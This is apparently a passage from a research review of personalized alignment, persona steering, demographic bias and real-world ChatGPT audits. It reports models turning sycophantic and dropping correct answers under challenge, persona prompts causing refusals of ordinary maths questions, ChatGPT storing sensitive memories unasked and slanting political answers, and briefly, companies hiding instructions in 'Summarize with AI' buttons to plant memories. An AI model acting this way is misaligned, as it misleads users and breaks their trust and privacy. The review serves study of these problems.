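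Chakraborty and colleagues' approach works less well for small groups. A small group supplies little data, so its reward model is unreliable, and using that model to protect the group doesn't help much. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that the method brought the minority close to parity only when it made up at least about 20% of users, its share in the original experiment. The paper's alternative learns a set of traits from everyone's choices and then learns only how much each group values each trait. In comparisons of answers, it won up to 20% more often than the earlier method, and the benefit was clearest for small minorities.

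A developer can also protect poorly served users by choosing whose opinions to collect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human answers for only 20% of comparisons and has an AI model guess the rest. The model guesses some people's preferences much less accurately than others'. The method estimates this accuracy for each person on a scale from 0 to 1 and prioritizes people with low values. In the main setting, an improvement for someone at 0.6 counts about four times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9. With this budget, the trained model recovered 75–86% of the difference between using only AI guesses and using only real answers. The "real" answers were synthetic, so the results might be less clear with human raters.

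Recent theory supports giving separate attention to groups and rare tastes. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) includes a lemma showing that training for the best average result can ignore a rare and difficult region of preferences. The paper also proves that if one model, told what the user wants, can come close to the best result for every preference, its worst result is equally close to the best achievable worst result. Protecting the worst-off users then doesn't require a compromise answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives guarantees for each group separately, even when groups overlap. These guarantees are much stronger when a group's members want similar things.

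### When personalized training can work at all

A method can only learn what people's choices reveal. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out what this requires, using the same kind of model as before:

score of answer a for user i = λᵢ · φ(a),

where φ(a) is a list of the answer's traits and λᵢ is how much user i values each one. The model has to learn both lists from choices.

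Suppose answers differ in brevity and warmth, and every user cares twice as much about brevity as about warmth. Their choices reveal how well each answer scores on that weighted combination, but not its brevity and warmth separately. Adding users who care mainly about warmth makes it possible to tell the two traits apart. Kang proves that if users' tastes vary in every direction that could change which answer is best for someone, a simple learner's total shortfall, compared with always giving each user the best answer, stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If tastes don't vary this way, the worst-case shortfall for a broad class of learners grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

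This gives developers a reason to include people with unusual tastes in the training data, even if the only goal is to serve everyone else. But the theorem assumes that each user has a clear best answer, and its limit can be very high. In Kang's main simulation, each of the ten users made about 40,000 choices, compared with 20 per user in Zhao and colleagues' training data. Enough variety among users makes efficient learning possible, but it may still take more feedback than an ordinary person gives.

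Lack of data may be one reason simple methods are hard to beat. Kang calls the evidence for personalized training mixed, and cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues as finding that models without personalization often match or exceed personalized ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the final answers. *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a model's internal numbers instead of training a reward model, and reports that combining the histories of 100 users worked better than adapting to each user separately.

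Real people are also harder to predict than simulated ones. In the study described at the start, which used real users' material, Zhang and colleagues trained several small reward models on people's ratings of personalized answers. The models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, so no model could have matched them all. Larger reward models don't reliably do better. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 20 billion weights scored 63–67% in three subject areas, while one with 7 billion from the same family scored 66–75%.

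### Rare tastes and demographic groups

Zhao and colleagues note that a group with minority preferences need not be a demographic minority. Their simulated users have no age, sex or race, so their results can't show which real groups would lose most from pooled training.

The two kinds of minority can still overlap. Chakraborty and colleagues cite research in which preferences varied strongly by race, age and gender. The survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues shows the link directly, because its groups are countries and the model served some of them worse than others before the remedy. But the experiment trained the model on each country's most popular answer. A Nigerian who disagrees with most other Nigerians is still in the minority under this method, and the training now pushes the model more strongly away from that person's answer.

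Even where tastes and demographics are linked, comparing demographic groups can hide most of the problem. Suppose a reward model is right 90% of the time for users with common tastes and 50% of the time for users with rare ones, and that 15% of women and 5% of men have rare tastes. Its accuracy is

- for women, 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 50% = 84%;
- for men, 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%.

An auditor who compared women with men would find a gap of 4 points, but the gap between users with common tastes and users with rare ones is 40 points. To find the larger gap, a developer can sort users by how often other users make the same choices, without asking anyone's sex or race.

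## Steering a model towards a persona or a group's opinions

Personalized reward models are designed to learn what each user wants. A developer can instead pick a group, such as Republicans or people who have never married, and set the model to answer as that group would. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this ability steerable pluralism. A steerable model takes a question and an attribute, which may be a group of people, a culture or a school of thought, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects the attribute.

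Suppose 55% of Republicans oppose a new tax, 30% support it and 15% are unsure. A model steered towards Republicans would normally give arguments against the tax. A model fitted to one Republican who supports it would take that person's view into account. Sorensen and colleagues use the term distributional pluralism for matching the group's whole spread of views, which here means giving answers against the tax 55% of the time and for it 30% of the time. They also describe Overton pluralism, where a single answer sets out all the reasonable positions.

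Steering is most straightforward when the attribute is a set of ideas, such as an ethical theory. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a theory may imply one answer to a dilemma, while the members of a population can still disagree about the answer.

### Thirteen groups and 156 versions

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested steering with answers from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a US survey. They defined 13 groups: two by politics, two by gender, and three each by education, household income and marital status. (A different Zhao led the work on PAFO.)

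A language model rewrote each survey question as a chat message and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. For each group, the researchers paired a reply arguing for the group's most common answer with a reply arguing for a different one, and labelled the first as preferred. They left out questions whose most common answer was the same in all the groups being compared. Groups defined by the same characteristic had the same number of training pairs, such as 28,170 each for Democrats and Republicans.

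They applied three methods to four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights:

- Prompting adds a line to the input that names the group and leaves the weights alone.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the preferred replies.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one, while keeping the model close to the original.

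Combining four models, 13 groups and three methods gives 156 versions. One method is a prompt that describes the user as a member of the group, so it is a user profile rather than an assistant persona. The other two methods build the group's opinions into the model's weights.

To score a version, the researchers used 265 questions that they had kept out of training. They calculated how probable the model found the replies arguing for each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's own. Then

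match rate = questions where the model's answer is the group's most common answer / all questions scored.

If 40% of a group answer "too little", 35% "about right" and 25% "too much", only "too little" counts as a match. A model that rates "about right" almost as probable as "too little" scores no higher for reflecting the group's disagreement.

### Every group gained, and the gaps widened

DPO raised the average match rate for all 13 groups. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups also grew for every characteristic, as it did under full personalization in the 1,000-user example. The table shows averages across the four models, with gaps in percentage points.

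| Characteristic | Gap before | Gap after | Highest match rate after | Lowest match rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 5.6 | 11.7 | Democrats, 53.4% | Republicans, 41.7% |
| Gender | 1.8 | 4.6 | Women, 48.2% | Men, 43.6% |
| Marital status | 0.4 | 4.2 | Never married, 49.1% | Married or partnered, 44.9% |
| Income | 0.8 | 3.2 | Low, 49.4% | High, 46.2% |
| Education | 2.1 | 2.9 | Some college, 48.4% | High school or less, 45.5% |

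Democrats started ahead and gained 12.9 points, compared with 6.8 for Republicans. Women started slightly behind men but gained about three times as much and overtook them.

Zhao and colleagues resampled the questions 1,000 times to check whether these differences depended on which questions they had chosen. The differences were statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status, but unresolved for education and income. For gender, the evidence that women gained more than men is stronger than the evidence that the gap widened. Women started behind men and ended ahead, so they had to gain about 3.6 points more than men before the gap could exceed its original size. The 95% interval for their extra gain runs from 2.5 to 9.9 points, so the gap may not have widened. The marital status result is close to borderline, with an interval that starts at 0.1. The researchers also trained each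 version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary across training runs.

A model could raise its match rate by favouring answers that are popular with everyone. To rule this out, the researchers looked at questions where groups had different most common answers. After DPO, a model chose its own group's top answer at a rate of 0.406. Models trained for the other groups chose that same answer at a rate of 0.280, and the original models at 0.291. DPO therefore taught the models something specific to each group, but on these questions they still missed their own group's top answer about 60% of the time.

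Prompting barely changed the match rate. Supervised fine-tuning raised it, but DPO raised it more in 83% of direct comparisons. Telling a model that the user is a Republican may therefore do little to make its answers resemble Republicans' answers.

Zhao and colleagues don't treat the unequal gains as proof of unfairness. One group's answers may be further from the original model's opinions, or its members may agree less with one another. They cite earlier evidence that training after the initial stage moves models towards left-leaning American opinions, which could make it harder to steer them towards Republicans' opinions. They did not test these explanations. One test would be to divide respondents into random groups, which would show how much of the inequality arises without any demographic difference.

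A higher match rate also does not necessarily make the service better. A Republican who wants help with a cover letter gains nothing from a model whose answers match most Republicans' views on immigration, and one who wants to test an argument may prefer answers that challenge it.

### Side effects on other questions

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether training on a group's opinions also changed how sycophantic the models were. The fine-tuned models received no information about a group in their input, so any change had to come from their weights. This differs from sycophancy from memory, which is caused by notes in the model's input.

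Three of the seven measures used Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Another model rated how warmly each reply affirmed the writer, how fully it accepted the writer's account, and how much it avoided giving a clear judgment. The other four used factual questions to test whether accuracy changed when the user suggested an answer, and whether the model abandoned a correct answer when the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

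The factual questions contained no demographic information, and the researchers filtered out Reddit posts that seemed to reveal the writer's characteristics. When people checked 120 of the remaining posts, they could still infer the writer's gender from 22 and marital status from 22, but politics from only one, so the political results are the most trustworthy.

Models trained on Democrats' answers affirmed the writers more than the original models did, and those trained on Republicans' answers affirmed them less. The increase appeared in three of the four models and the decrease in all four. The two versions differed by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. When users challenged it, the Llama model trained on Democrats' answers changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 18.5% of questions, compared with 25.3% for the version trained on Republicans' answers.

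An average of the seven measures hides much of this because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a version becomes more affirming by 1.2 standard deviations, less accepting of the user's account by 0.9 and less likely to give way by 0.3, the average change across these three measures is zero, but the average size of the changes is 0.8. Across the 156 versions, the average size of the changes was twice what the overall average suggested. A developer who used a single score and ignored changes below a quarter of a standard deviation would have passed 9 of the 52 DPO versions even though at least one measure in each had moved by more than one standard deviation.

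Only three of the seven measures varied between groups by more than chance would explain: affirming the writer, losing accuracy under challenge, and abandoning correct answers. The evidence that each group has a distinct pattern is weaker for the other four measures.

Some of what these tests measure as sycophancy may be opinion. In one post, a man had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, and then argued with his supervisor over a lunch break. The model trained on Democrats' answers defended him and suggested that the employer might have staffing problems, while the one trained on Republicans' answers pointed to workplace policies. For both models, the training question most similar to the post asked whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family, and the two groups' most common answers were opposite. The models may have carried over a view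 about work and family instead of learning to agree with users more or less, but users get different advice in either case.

### Assigned identities and reasoning

Most research on assistant personas uses prompts. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava et al., 2023) gave four models 19 personas, such as "a physically-disabled person" or "a lifelong Republican", and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects including maths, law and medicine. Asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. With the persona of a physically disabled person, however, it scored 33% lower on average than with an able-bodied persona, and 58% of its errors were refusals to answer, sometimes with the explanation that a disabled person couldn't do the calculation.

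The models also reasoned worse on questions they did answer, which is harder to spot than a refusal. In college maths, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 39% lower when playing a Trump supporter than when playing an Obama supporter, on questions it had attempted in both roles. Telling it not to stereotype made little difference. Making the persona an expert, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, helped much more, but a developer can't do that for an assistant that may receive any kind of question.

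These results are now dated. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the four models, already showed a significant drop on at least one set of questions for only 42% of personas, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5. One of the prompts also told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which invited it to guess what disabled people can't do.

*DIF* (Yin and Huang, 2025) ran a similar test on eight newer or smaller models with 1,000 grade-school maths problems. The baseline prompt described "a helpful American assistant", and the other prompts added a group. The table shows the number of correct answers for four of the models.

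| Model | Baseline | Physically disabled | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 302 | 165 | 210 | 264 | 270 |
| Mistral 7B | 258 | 218 | 224 | 224 | 243 |
| Gemma 9B | 472 | 469 | 463 | 475 | 474 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 597 | 597 | 592 | 598 | 590 |

The disabled persona cut the smallest Llama model's correct answers by almost half but did not reduce the largest's. Across the eight models, scores tended to vary less between personas in those that solved more problems. The smallest model did worse with the Asian persona than with the Black and White ones, contrary to a common stereotype about maths. Yin and Huang also replaced the group names with random strings. Real group names changed accuracy significantly more than random strings did in four models, including Llama 3.3 70B, although no persona changed Llama 3.3 70B's score by more than 13 questions.

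As with user profiles, a drop in performance after adding a persona doesn't prove that a stereotype caused it. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models personas that consisted only of a name or a favourite colour, and found drops of almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that telling a model it was an expert did not reliably make it more accurate, while telling it that it was a layperson or a child often made it less accurate.

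Personas can also affect models that carry out tasks in several steps. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, found the largest changes in a card game. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when its persona was from Africa and rose to 77.0 when its persona was White. Qwen3-235B did worst with the White persona, falling from 61.7 to 37.9. Scores on database tasks changed by less than three points under every racial or regional persona. The paper gives no margins of error, and its baseline left out the opening exchange that assigned the persona, so part of each drop may have nothing to do with race. The results are good evidence that personas make some models unreliable, though not that one group consistently does worst.

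The models in these retests are much less capable than the best ones available in late 2026. The improvement from small models to large ones suggests that assigning an identity now harms a model's basic maths less than it used to, but it doesn't show whether models portray those identities accurately.

### From persona to caricature

A model can reason well in a persona and still caricature the persona's group. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as a simulated person who is distinguishable from the model's default (individuation) and whose distinguishing features are overdone (exaggeration). They found that GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it simulated political and marginalized groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

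Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, suggest a reason. Much of the text that names an identity is written by outsiders, while members of the group often write without mentioning it. A model given an identity label may therefore imitate the outsiders. From 3,200 participants, the researchers collected answers by members of 16 groups and imitations of those groups by non-members, then checked which the models' answers resembled more. Answers in the persona of a non-binary person or someone with impaired vision were often closer to the imitations. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model began by explaining that it couldn't see the border. The researchers found no such effect on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic. The models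 date from 2023, but the explanation applies to any model that learns mainly from online text.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) measured exaggeration by asking 23 open models to rate texts with and without a demographic persona, then comparing the results with 43,402 ratings by people whose backgrounds were known. The table gives some of their results on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column shows how far a group's average rating was from the overall average, and the last column shows how far the persona moved the ratings of models trained to follow instructions.

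| Rating and group | Real difference | Shift caused by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, Black raters | +0.028 | +0.003 |

Black raters found the comments somewhat more offensive than average, but the persona overstated the difference by about half. For women, the persona created a difference where almost none existed, and for Asian raters, it moved the models' politeness ratings in the wrong direction. Personas can also understate a difference, as in the last row.

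Because of these errors, the models' offensiveness ratings matched Black raters' less closely with a Black persona than with no persona. The similarity fell by 0.074, and by 0.087 for Black women, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Averaged over all groups and tasks, personas barely changed the match for these models, because gains for groups such as White people and men offset losses for others. In versions of the models without instruction training, personas improved the match for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that this training contributes to the problem.

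Other tests also give little reason to assume that a persona labeled as a member of a group will answer as that group does. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), two of five models were further from real people's opinions than a random baseline. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that different personas gave very similar answers, and that the persona whose answers were closest to a group's judgments was not always the one describing that group.

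### Does the most common answer represent the group?

Training on a group's most common answer works against members who hold a different view, as it did in the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues. In the example where 40% of a group answer "too little", even a model with a perfect score gives an answer that the other 60% did not choose. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in their training data, every answer except the most common one is treated as wrong, even if a large minority chose it.

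Using only the top answer can also make groups look far more divided than they are. Suppose 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans answer yes to a yes-or-no question. The groups differ by only four points, but their most common answers are opposite, so training would push one model to argue for yes and the other for no. The study's filter keeps questions like this and discards ones where both groups lean the same way, even if one leans much more strongly.

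The 13 groups leave out some people and combine others. The researchers left out independents who lean towards neither party, and they had no group for people who are neither male nor female. They counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it, and they combined divorced, separated and widowed people.

The best argument for giving a group's most common answer is that an assistant often gives only one opinion in a conversation. If it knows nothing about a user except their group, that answer is the best single guess. Reproducing the group's full distribution of opinions is useful for simulating a survey, but it serves individual users worse, for the same reason that choosing between long and short answers at random did.

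Someone must also decide whose spread of views the model should copy. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether that should be all users, a local community, experts or marginalized groups, and warns that the existing distribution of opinion may itself reflect inequality. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that copies a population will repeat that population's harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

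I think the objection is decisive when an assistant infers a user's group and then adopts that group's opinions without being asked. The user has views of their own, and the assistant can ask about them or set out the main positions. The objection is much weaker when someone asks how Republicans tend to see a tax, because then the question is about the group. Even then, a breakdown such as "55% oppose it and 30% support it" is a better answer than one written in the voice of a Republican who is certain that the tax is wrong.

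## Audits of assistants in real use

Most of the experiments so far used invented users or questions written for a test. An audit examines the assistant people already use, with their own requests, stored memories or accounts, so it gives better evidence of how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. Getting the data is difficult because the company holds the chats and outside researchers have to persuade users to share theirs.

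### Replaying real requests under different names

Eloundou and colleagues work at OpenAI, so they could use 1.1 million English requests that paying ChatGPT subscribers had sent up to January 2024. GPT-4o sorted many of them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or recommending restaurants. The researchers then had six OpenAI models answer the requests again, varying the user's stored name. No user saw these new answers. The study used 30 names to compare men with women and another 320 to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users.

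GPT-4o also did most of the judging. It rated answers on nine quality criteria, including accuracy and clarity. It also compared pairs of answers to the same request, one for each group, and looked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

Counting such pairs is not enough, because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model ignores names and answers a career question with "nurse" half the time and "doctor" half the time. If the researchers draw one answer for Mary and one for John, 25% of pairs will have Mary as the nurse and John as the doctor. A simple count would report a 25% rate of stereotyping in a model that treats the two identically. But another 25% of pairs will have the roles reversed, so the researchers subtract:

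net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs.

For this model the net rate is zero. If Mary instead gets "nurse" 60% of the time and John 40%, the stereotyped share is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, the reversed share is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and the net rate is 20%. That is also the difference between 60% and 40%, so with two possible answers the net rate equals the effect of the name on how often the model answers "nurse".

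The researchers also had to correct the grader, GPT-4o. When it was told which answer had gone to which group, it labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They therefore hid the groups and asked it which answer would stereotypically go to which group. Across the 66 tasks, pairs that reversed the stereotype were then only about a tenth as common as pairs that matched it, so chance explained little of what GPT-4o flagged.

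### Small differences, mostly in stories

GPT-4o's ratings showed no statistically significant difference in quality between GPT-4o mini's answers to men and women, or between its answers to different racial groups. On a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%, but it was higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task.

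The overall rate can be low even when the rate for a single task is much higher. If 2% of requests were for stories and the net rate for stories was 2%, stories would add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate.

Racial stereotypes mostly scored lower than gender stereotypes. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, because a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Gender stereotypes were most common when the names being compared sounded White and least common when they sounded Asian, perhaps because the models were worse at distinguishing Asian men's names from Asian women's names.

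Stereotypes were about twice as common when the user's name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in custom instructions, a short profile that users write themselves. The tasks with high rates of stereotypes were largely the same in both cases.

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards answers for scoring well, can push out rare tastes, but it also made harmful gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less common, depending on the model and task. One request in the public data was "What is 44:4". Before this stage, GPT-4o mini's answer to Melissa described a ratio of adults to infants, and its answer to Anthony described chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, both answers gave 44 divided by 4 as 11.

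### How far to trust the name study

The results depend on what GPT-4o rates as a harmful stereotype. To check these ratings, Eloundou and colleagues had people judge a sample of answers to publicly available requests. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings followed people's average ratings, and how often the two agreed on which answer fitted the stereotype.

| Comparison | Correlation | Same direction |
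|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 41.8% |

The gender results are therefore much more trustworthy than the racial ones, and GPT-4o's ratings are weak evidence about stereotypes of Hispanic users. Disagreement among people doesn't seem to fully explain GPT-4o's weak result there, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 on the same comparison. All these figures are rough because they come from only a few dozen pairs.

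The measure also detects some biases better than others. GPT-4o judged one pair of answers at a time, under instructions to disregard minor differences. It could recognize a stereotype in a story about a princess, but might not flag a pair of answers that gave salaries of $112,000 and $120,000. A consistent gap of that kind appears only in averages over many answers, such as those in the salary experiments.

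The researchers replayed only the first message of each chat. If a new name changes the first reply, the user's real second message may no longer make sense, so the rest of the chat can't be replayed. The results therefore leave out any effects that build up over a long conversation. The researchers also gave the models no information about the user except a name, and the earlier experiments suggest that names may understate the effect of richer cues. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats.

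Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same private chats, but OpenAI published the instructions it uses to insert a profile into ChatGPT's input, so other researchers can run similar tests with any profile.

### The same test on newer models

All six models are now old, but OpenAI still uses a version of the test. It reports the scores in system cards, the documents that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. In the version described in the GPT-5.5 card, the user gives a man's or a woman's name in a short conversation and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. OpenAI chose the test's more than 600 requests because GPT-4o mini had given highly biased answers to them. The company considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten.

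The scores were 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.00997 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, where lower is better. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. There is no clear progress across the four releases.

If these scores are proportions, GPT-5.5's net rate was about 11% on the hard requests, or 1.1% when divided by ten to estimate ordinary use. The second figure is more than ten times the 2024 ceiling, but it doesn't show that newer models are more biased. Dividing by ten is a crude estimate, and the name also appears in the conversation, where it may have more influence than a stored note. The scores are useful for comparing these models with one another, but not for estimating how many users encounter a stereotype.

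OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.6, and both system cards placed it just before the chapter on severe risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has no bias evaluation in the chapters before the one on severe risks. The company may still run the test privately or report it elsewhere. If it has stopped publishing the scores, people outside OpenAI can no longer track them from one model to the next.

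### What ChatGPT stores about people

An assistant may know much more about someone than their name. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examines what ChatGPT had stored about real users. The GDPR, the European data-protection law, lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users used this right to obtain their histories and donated them to the researchers, who found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the users.

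Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed a message in which the user seemed to ask for one. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they would have missed requests such as "from now on, call me Sam". The true share of requested memories could be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that ChatGPT mostly decided what to keep.

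GPT-4o then classified what the memories contained. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them, and data in the law's special categories, which include health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions, in 7%. More than half of participants (54%) had at least one memory of the latter kind. Health was the most common subject. About half of all memories recorded something psychological, such as a goal, a belief or, in one example, a fear of failure when making career decisions.

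OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked. About 144 of the 2,050 memories (7%) were sensitive. Even if all 84 requested memories were among them, roughly 60 sensitive memories would have been stored without a request. The exact number is uncertain because GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

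These memories can act as cues to a user's group, and a note about a religious festival or a pregnancy may reveal more than a first name does. The researchers judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said. An assistant's guesses about a person would most likely appear in the remaining 16%, about 330 memories, though a memory can go beyond the user's words without being a stereotype.

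The data can't show whether ChatGPT's memory works differently for men and women. Of the 80 participants, 58 were men and 21 were women, and two-thirds were under 35. ChatGPT's newer memory system, which summarizes chats in the background, probably gives users even less control over each memory entry.

CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), a journalism magazine's review of recent research, reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that assistants sometimes brought back memories users had deleted. Other people can also add memories. Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling the user's assistant to remember them as trusted sources or recommend their products first.

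One remedy is to reword a request before the assistant sees it. The memory study trained open models to do this, and over 94% of the reworded requests no longer linked the user to the sensitive information. The study checked that each request kept its meaning, but not whether the answers were as good. An answer might be worse, for example, if the rewording hid a patient's sex.

### Political answers before the 2026 midterms

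The Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton University tested what ChatGPT does with the information it stores about users. Its preliminary report, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), covers 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. From 31 October to 3 November, participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts.

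The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. They included how tariffs had affected the country and whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. Participants also told the researchers their party and voting plans, but the researchers did not share these with ChatGPT, so it could match its answers to a participant's politics only by using information from that person's account.

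Each account sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's wording varies from one answer to the next, so the researchers used the repeats to measure how much answers differ when the memory setting stays the same. This serves the same purpose as subtracting reversed pairs in the name study. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory had been on.

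With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale. The average doesn't show whether every answer moved very slightly or one in twelve moved by a full point, which a user could notice.

In a separate comparison, the difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory. The statistical evidence for this result is stronger than for the one about the participant's own party, which was significant only at the 5% level.

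The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers also found no substantial differences in tone or sources. The slant seems to have come from emphasis. For example, ChatGPT might give two users accurate answers about tariffs but begin one with higher prices and the other with protected factory jobs.

This is good evidence that memory changed the answers, because the researchers compared each person's account with itself. But the comparison probably misses some of ChatGPT's personalization. The Princeton researchers note that even with memory off, models often have access to a user's full name and approximate location, so the impersonal answers may have been partly personalized. Participants could also hide any part of an answer before sharing it, which may have removed some of the most personal material.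 The researchers warn that their figures may change as they refine the method and data.

Earlier work had similar findings. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* asked GPT-4o eight questions using three accounts created for the study. GPT-4o mentioned "economy" and "local" more in its answers to the account with Republican views, and "democracy" and "global" more in its answers to the account with Democratic views. CJR describes a 38-person study by researchers at MIT and Penn State in which memory made models mirror users' political views. The Princeton report also cites Chang and Chen (2026) among studies finding that personalization can affect a chatbot's answer without the chatbot mentioning the personalization.

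ChatGPT's memory was also erratic in the small test. It stored nothing after a set of political statements was repeated ten times. It saved the Democratic account's opinion on abortion after a longer discussion, and then saved that account's support for gun control after a single sentence. But it saved nothing from eleven messages in favour of gun rights from the Republican account. The order of topics differed, so this isn't evidence of political bias in what ChatGPT stores, but it does show that two people who are equally open about their views can end up with very different profiles.

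Party affiliation differs from race and sex because people choose it and federal discrimination law generally doesn't protect it. A shift towards a user's own party is also closer to sycophancy than to prejudice, since it gives people more of what they already believe. The audit shows that ChatGPT can pick up a trait from a user's history, and that this can affect its answers to questions that don't mention the trait. It would take a separate audit to find out whether the same happens with race or sex, and by how much.

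### Small differences at the scale of a billion users

A net rate below 0.1% and a shift of 0.08 points both sound negligible, until someone multiplies them by the number of users. Suppose a billion people each send ten requests a week, the assistant knows the user's name in 15% of them, and the net rate of harmful stereotypes is 0.1%. Treating each stereotyped pair as one affected request gives

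1 billion × 10 × 0.15 × 0.001 = 1.5 million affected requests a week.

On the same assumptions, an individual user would encounter one every 667 weeks, or about once in 13 years. Both numbers are correct, but neither is very useful without the other.

Before calling a bias small, a developer should look at heavy users and at the tasks with the worst rates, because averages over all users and tasks describe heavy users' experience badly. One stereotyped story in 13 years does very little harm to anyone, but a teacher who had asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for 250 stories a year, with their name stored, would have received about five stereotyped ones a year at a net rate of 2%.

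The direction of the difference also matters. If an assistant suggests slightly low salaries to women, the errors all push the same way and widen the pay gap. In the midterm audit, answers shifted towards the party the user already supported. Provided that the two parties' supporters used ChatGPT about equally, any effect of these shifts on votes would largely cancel in the final count, but any effect on voters' views would still move the two groups further apart. If answers to each group shifted by 0.10 standard deviations towards its own party, Democrats and Republicans would receive answers 0.20 standard deviations further apart.

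Surveys cited in the Princeton report found that between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. Even at 8%, over 20 million people could be affected. But the audit measured answers, not users' opinions, so its result can't be used to estimate how many people changed their minds.

A small bias in one widely used assistant is also harder to escape than the same average bias spread over many human advisers. If some career advisers underestimate women and others don't, a woman can get a second opinion. But if everyone she asks uses the same assistant, their advice will tend to be wrong in the same way.

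Scale affects the cost of a remedy too. Suppose fixing a bias has a one-off cost F, such as engineers' time, and that the service has N users. Let b be the average benefit of the fix per user and c the average cost of its side effects per user. Then the fix is worthwhile if

N × b > N × c + F, or b − c > F / N.

With F at $5 million and N at a billion users, F / N is half a cent. A company of that size therefore can't reasonably argue that a bias is too small to be worth its engineers' time. But the side effects of a fix grow with N as much as the benefits do. When Fang and colleagues trained small models to disregard irrelevant profiles, the models became a few points worse at following instructions. Across a billion users, a loss like that could easily outweigh the benefit of removing a very rare stereotype.

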